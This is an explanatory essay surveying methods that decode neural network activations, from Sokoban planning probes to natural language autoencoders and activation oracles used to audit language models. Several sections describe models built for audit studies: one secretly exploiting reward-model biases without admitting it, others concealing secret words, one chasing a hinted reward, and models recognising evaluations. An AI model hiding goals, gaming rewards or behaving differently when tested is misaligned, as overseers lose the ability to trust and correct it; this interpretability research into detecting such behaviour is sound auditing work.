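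Even with a shared format, a scene may have more than one correct future. Boduljak and colleagues therefore created artificial scenes with 64 possible futures each, by keeping the objects' starting positions the same and varying their speeds. From a single frame, a model trained on squared error predicted object outlines that overlapped the true ones by only 5%. For a model that samples possible futures, the average of 64 predictions overlapped by 7%, and the best of the 64 by 48%. Picking the best sample favours the sampling model, but the low score for its own average shows how much averaging contributes to the failure.

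### When nobody knows the intermediate states

A decoded state is easiest to check when rules or recordings determine what it should be. The Game of Life has fixed rules, a game simulator can play out the moves that MuZero considered, and a video contains the later frames. But a network might skip a step or compute the answer another way, so a mismatch with the true state doesn't prove that the decoder failed.

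There is usually no record of a network's plan to check a decoder against, because nobody knows which possibilities the network considered. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by decoding the future actions of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Rather than decode whole boards, they trained linear probes to predict for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own movements. The agent's later behaviour supplied the correct answers for both.

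The probes did far better than similar probes given only the visible board, so they weren't simply computing the solution from the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The decoded plans became more accurate when the agent had to wait five turns before its first move, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to make it represent the long route as its plan. Doing this in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random directions of similar size. It made the agent push a box the long way in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%.

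This is good evidence that the agent uses the decoded plans. The chess decoder had no comparable test, because its output gave the researchers no specific plan to change. But the Sokoban method depends on guessing in advance what a plan consists of, so it could miss the plans of an agent that planned in terms nobody thought to test.

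## What changes when the decoder writes text?

Unlike the Sokoban probes, a decoder that writes text can mention things nobody thought to look for. Text is especially useful for language models, whose activations can encode things that are hard to draw, such as the word a line of verse will end with. But a decoder that writes fluent English can invent details as easily as an image generator can.

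A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation can encode much more than its own token because the layers also bring in information from earlier tokens.

### Other inputs with nearly the same activation

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, decode an activation into a set of inputs that produce nearly the same one. Exact matches are rare, so they accept any input x that comes close enough to the target activation a:

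D(F(x), a) ≤ ε

Here F(x) is the activation for x, D is a measure of distance and ε is a small threshold. The decoder is a small language model that receives a and writes possible inputs one token at a time. It is trained to recover the exact original input, so its samples would vary too little. Huang and colleagues therefore add noise to a and make the decoder choose unlikely tokens more often. They then run every sample through the network under study to check whether its activation falls within the threshold, which is the same check as the re-encoding distance for generated images.

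One test network counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because v occurs eight times before the bar. It is right 99.5% of the time on new strings. The network has two layers, each with an attention step, which copies information between tokens, followed by a step that processes each token separately.

Suppose the string asks about the letter g, which occurs three times. Huang and colleagues decoded the activations at three points:

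- After the first attention step, the activation at the final g gives samples that all ask about g. In some of them g occurs three times and in others four, so the count is still imprecise.
- After the rest of the first layer, g occurs exactly three times in every sample within the threshold.
- In the second layer, attention copies information to the colon, where the network produces its answer. The samples now ask about c, m and other letters, but the count is still three.

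The network has therefore kept the count and mostly dropped the letter, which it no longer needs. To check that the network uses this path, Huang and colleagues replaced the output of an attention step with the output for a string that differed in one letter. Doing this in either layer accounted for the whole change in the answer. Replacing the second layer's output after the first's made almost no further difference, as expected if the first layer passes the count to the second.

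The method also revealed a pattern that few people would have thought to test for. In a network that adds three-digit numbers, the activations usually encode the two tens digits separately. But when those digits add up to 9, the samples contain 7 + 2, 6 + 3 and 5 + 4 interchangeably, so the activation encodes only the sum. A sum of 9 is the only one that lets a carry from the ones column pass through to the hundreds.

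The threshold is a weak point, because Huang and colleagues adjusted it until they could read coherent concepts from the samples. A looser threshold would make an activation look less informative, while too little variety in the samples would make it look more informative, as it does with images. In one task, they listed every possible input to check whether the samples had missed any, but nobody could do that for ordinary English. The largest model they studied had 1.5 billion weights, and comparing dozens of samples would be slow for a long conversation.

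### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a decoder that describes the activation. The work is mainly on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

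average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where V writes z from h

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true. Suppose an activation is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the verbaliser writes "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog, and the reconstructor turns "dog" into 1 and "cat" into −1, the error is zero.

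To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on examples of ordinary descriptions. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages of text and list what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without it, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

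Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser, which writes several descriptions of the same activation, to favour the ones with the lowest reconstruction error. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording fairly close to the style it learned from the summaries. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions by ordinary regression. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions also became more informative, although the gains were sometimes small. On one set of classification questions, a reader could answer 86% from the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, up from 83%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so the pair wasn't relying on odd spelling or punctuation to pass information.

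### A Russian answer to an English question

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five such transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model later used and almost never named any other.

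This suggested that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were useful, because the training data exist independently of the verbaliser.

A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score answers during training. They had then taught it to exploit most of these biases without admitting it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. AI agents had to discover the motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents with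 other interpretability tools but no descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time.

The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented study. Those weights, rather than the activation, might explain why its text mentioned reward models. But text from verbalisers for a later layer didn't mention reward models. If those verbalisers began from the same weights, the layer the activation came from must have mattered.

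### Answering questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a specific question, such as whether the model is being tested, instead of writing a general description. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the term in 2025. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual oracle as a lightly retrained copy of the model under study that receives a question and that model's activations.

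Questions let an auditor ask directly about a topic, but they also suggest possible answers. For the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, rewording a question could change the scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A verbaliser's unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than a "yes" to the question "Is the user Russian?", because the question already contains the hint.

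Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, also report invented and vague answers. They improved the training in four ways, which made the oracles easier to use but only slightly more capable. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared the two kinds of decoder on the same activations and found that an oracle's answers and an autoencoder's descriptions shared only a minority of their concepts. Both could be accurate while reporting only some of what the activations contain.

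### Is the decoder just reading the input back?

If an activation preserves most of the input text, a decoder can recover the text and answer questions using its own general knowledge. An auditor would then learn little about the model under study that they couldn't learn by reading the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They define privileged information as information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

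One test compared two older decoders, LIT and Patchscopes, on questions about facts such as a country's currency. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about the activations of a whole text. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a language model without training it for the task. With Llama 3.1 as both the model under study and the decoder, LIT was right 64% of the time on average and Patchscopes 38%. A copy of Llama that received the original text instead of the activations was also right 64% of the time.

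Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary Llama that read only these imperfect reconstructions again averaged about 64%. LIT may have used the activations in some richer way, but it could have reached its score without doing so.

A second experiment used facts that only the model under study had learned. Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and so on, and trained that model on their biographies. When the details fitted the names, as with a typically Italian name and Italy, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details between people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original, stereotypical details better than the ones the model under study had learned. When the countries and foods were imaginary too, neither decoder got any answers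 right.

They also reversed the experiment by training only the decoder on the imaginary facts. Given activations from a model that had never encountered those facts, LIT gave the "right" answer to 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the topic. Each topic had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were lucky guesses, but the imaginary words could only have come from the decoder.

The failures on imaginary facts are less conclusive. In a version of the experiment with fewer possible answers, a linear probe trained directly on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so the activations may not have encoded the facts very clearly. Li and colleagues also didn't test natural language autoencoders.

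### The same text, different secrets

A good reply to this objection needs models that read the same text but have learned different things. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took four language models with publicly released autoencoders and studied three versions of each, which had learned to hint at the secret word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying it. They did not retrain the verbalisers for the altered models.

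All three versions of a model received the same prompts, none of which contained any of the secret words. The descriptions of each version named its own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, depending on the model and the word, and another version's at no more than 2.8%. A decoder that only recovered the prompt would have given the same descriptions for all three. The secret could not have come from the verbaliser's weights either, because the verbaliser had learned only from the unaltered model. This is good evidence that the descriptions can contain privileged information.

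The approach can also compare two models directly. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word, then decoded the difference. This revealed the word for most of the altered models, though a single word that a model has been trained to conceal is probably much easier to detect than a fact about one of many invented people.

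*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) offers a different kind of reply, with evidence that a description can be useful even when all the information in it came from the input. Bazzani and Mossing asked the language model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 wordings of the questions, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The text did contain the answers, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better by reading it. But Qwen's activations evidently encoded more than Qwen could report when asked.

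### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

A description can reflect the activation and still contain many false details. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention. They found that claims about a text's themes were more often true than claims about details, and that training didn't reduce the overall rate of false claims.

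Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that, for the four autoencoders Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. Some of these claims may still be correct, because a guess about the next sentence can be right even if nothing in the text implies it. The descriptions still contained enough information for another language model, reading nothing else, to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

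*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests whether the reconstructor responds to individual claims. The test changes one claim at a time to a false alternative, such as a different colour for a mirror, and measures how much the reconstruction worsens. With the released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, the original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had a noticeable effect when changed, and this figure stayed between 1.6% and 4.2% across the three thresholds Dingeto tried.

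This 2% is a lower bound. In a separate check, where the activation was known to encode a topic, the reconstruction revealed that topic only 28% of the time. If the main test were equally insensitive, the true figure would be around 7%, which is still low. Replacing the content words with blanks ruined the reconstruction but paraphrasing didn't, so the score seems to depend on the general subject rather than the details.

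Many of the details were probably never in the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general subject. But the verbaliser had learned from summaries that included specific examples, because the writing instructions encouraged them. It may therefore fill in a plausible name, just as an image decoder colours grass green in a greyscale photograph.

Dingeto also found false wording that did affect the reconstruction. The experiment used stories built from a template, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes much like the swapped "cat" and "dog". To confirm this, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not learned from the same verbaliser. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims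 kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

Translating the text into French might not expose a code of this kind, because a false "red" would become "rouge", which is just as false. An independent reconstructor is a better control. But Dingeto's evidence comes from small, artificial models and doesn't show that Anthropic's autoencoders use such codes.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study with added linear predictors that keep selected facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly and no codes appeared. In a small pretrained language model, the verbaliser was right less than half the time, but an independent probe could usually distinguish its true claims from its false ones. However, someone has to choose the facts in advance, which loses part of the advantage of an open-ended description.

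### Identifying an activation without explaining it

So far, the false claims have mostly been about the input, so an auditor can check them by reading it. Claims about what the model is doing are harder to check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction cannot verify them even in principle.

A description might state that an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second part doesn't lower the score. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only as far as the new words change the reconstruction. The score measures whether the description picks out the activation, so a description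 can score well while being wrong about the activation's role.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", which shows that the feature played a part in the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests with their descriptions. In one, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also indicated in the prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers then took the descriptions from one token and replaced statements that even numbers were rewarded with statements that they were penalised. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the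 model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activation.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice, but point out that it could represent the instructions in the prompt rather than a belief about rewards. They also note that the experiment tested the claim, while the reconstruction score did not. That seems right, and it limits what a high score can show. The descriptions were still useful, because the researchers used them to decide what to change.

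The same dispute arises when researchers use descriptions to detect whether a model recognises a test. Anthropic reports that 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, produced descriptions that mentioned being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts from eleven tests to be more realistic, such mentions stayed level or became less common on every test. But Šekrst and Geld observe that an activation that encoded only how artificial a prompt looks would show the same pattern. To show that the activation also works as recognition of a test, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model behaved as it does when it treats a situation as real.

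### Rewarding more than the average

Part of the trouble may be that the reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error is again an average, this time of all the activations that fit a description. Adding a detail that narrows the possibilities without changing their average therefore brings no reward.

Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally common activations of length one: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" is informative because it rules out the last two, but the average of the remaining activations is still (0, 0). The reconstructor must return a vector of length one, and whichever it chooses, the expected squared error is 2. "Horizontal" therefore scores no better than an empty description.

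Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and has the reconstructor remove it using the description. If the noisy activation lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), so the reconstructor can remove the noise more accurately. The reward adds up this benefit over many noise levels, so it depends on the whole distribution of activations that fit the description.

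The table compares Flow-NLA with Lek and colleagues' own versions of the standard method. Unsupported claims include those that the source text contradicts.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Right continuation, standard | Right continuation, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
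| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

The descriptions remained almost as useful and contained noticeably fewer unsupported claims, though well over half of the claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't check claims against the source either, so it can still favour false wording that helps the reconstructor.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly. For the last 50 rounds of training, another language model read the source text and several possible continuations, then rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the verbaliser became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the activations. However, the method neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, so it does not address Šekrst and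 Geld's problem.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make descriptions less useful to an auditor. Results on all their tests improved a lot in the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words, but got worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written. Reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training gradually replaces details that have little effect on reconstruction with details that help it more. An auditor who chose the autoencoder with the best reconstruction score could therefore get a worse tool for some purposes.

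### Checking one claim at a time

Text decoders fill gaps from their training just as image decoders do, but they don't have to fill every gap. A sentence can mention a handbag without specifying its shade, which a picture cannot do. However, a verbaliser can leave out too much. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions made fewer of them mainly by becoming vague, much as an averaged image is blurred. One described a text about a Korean-language event at a university as an announcement "involving Korean language or cultural participation".

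A description also consists of separate claims, which makes it easier to check which parts to trust. Researchers can compare each claim with the source text, delete it, or reverse it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true. When they decoded the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several positions were also more likely to be true. A picture of a flamingo is much harder to divide into separate claims, because a single patch of pink may depict the bird's colour, shape and position at once.

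The claims in a description aren't fully independent. If a description mentions a rabbit three times, reversing one mention may have little effect because the other two still convey it, so a test that changes one claim at a time can underestimate how much the rabbit matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed every rabbit in the description to a mouse, the rhyming "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, then altered the activation to match. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the change produced the intended result only about half the time.
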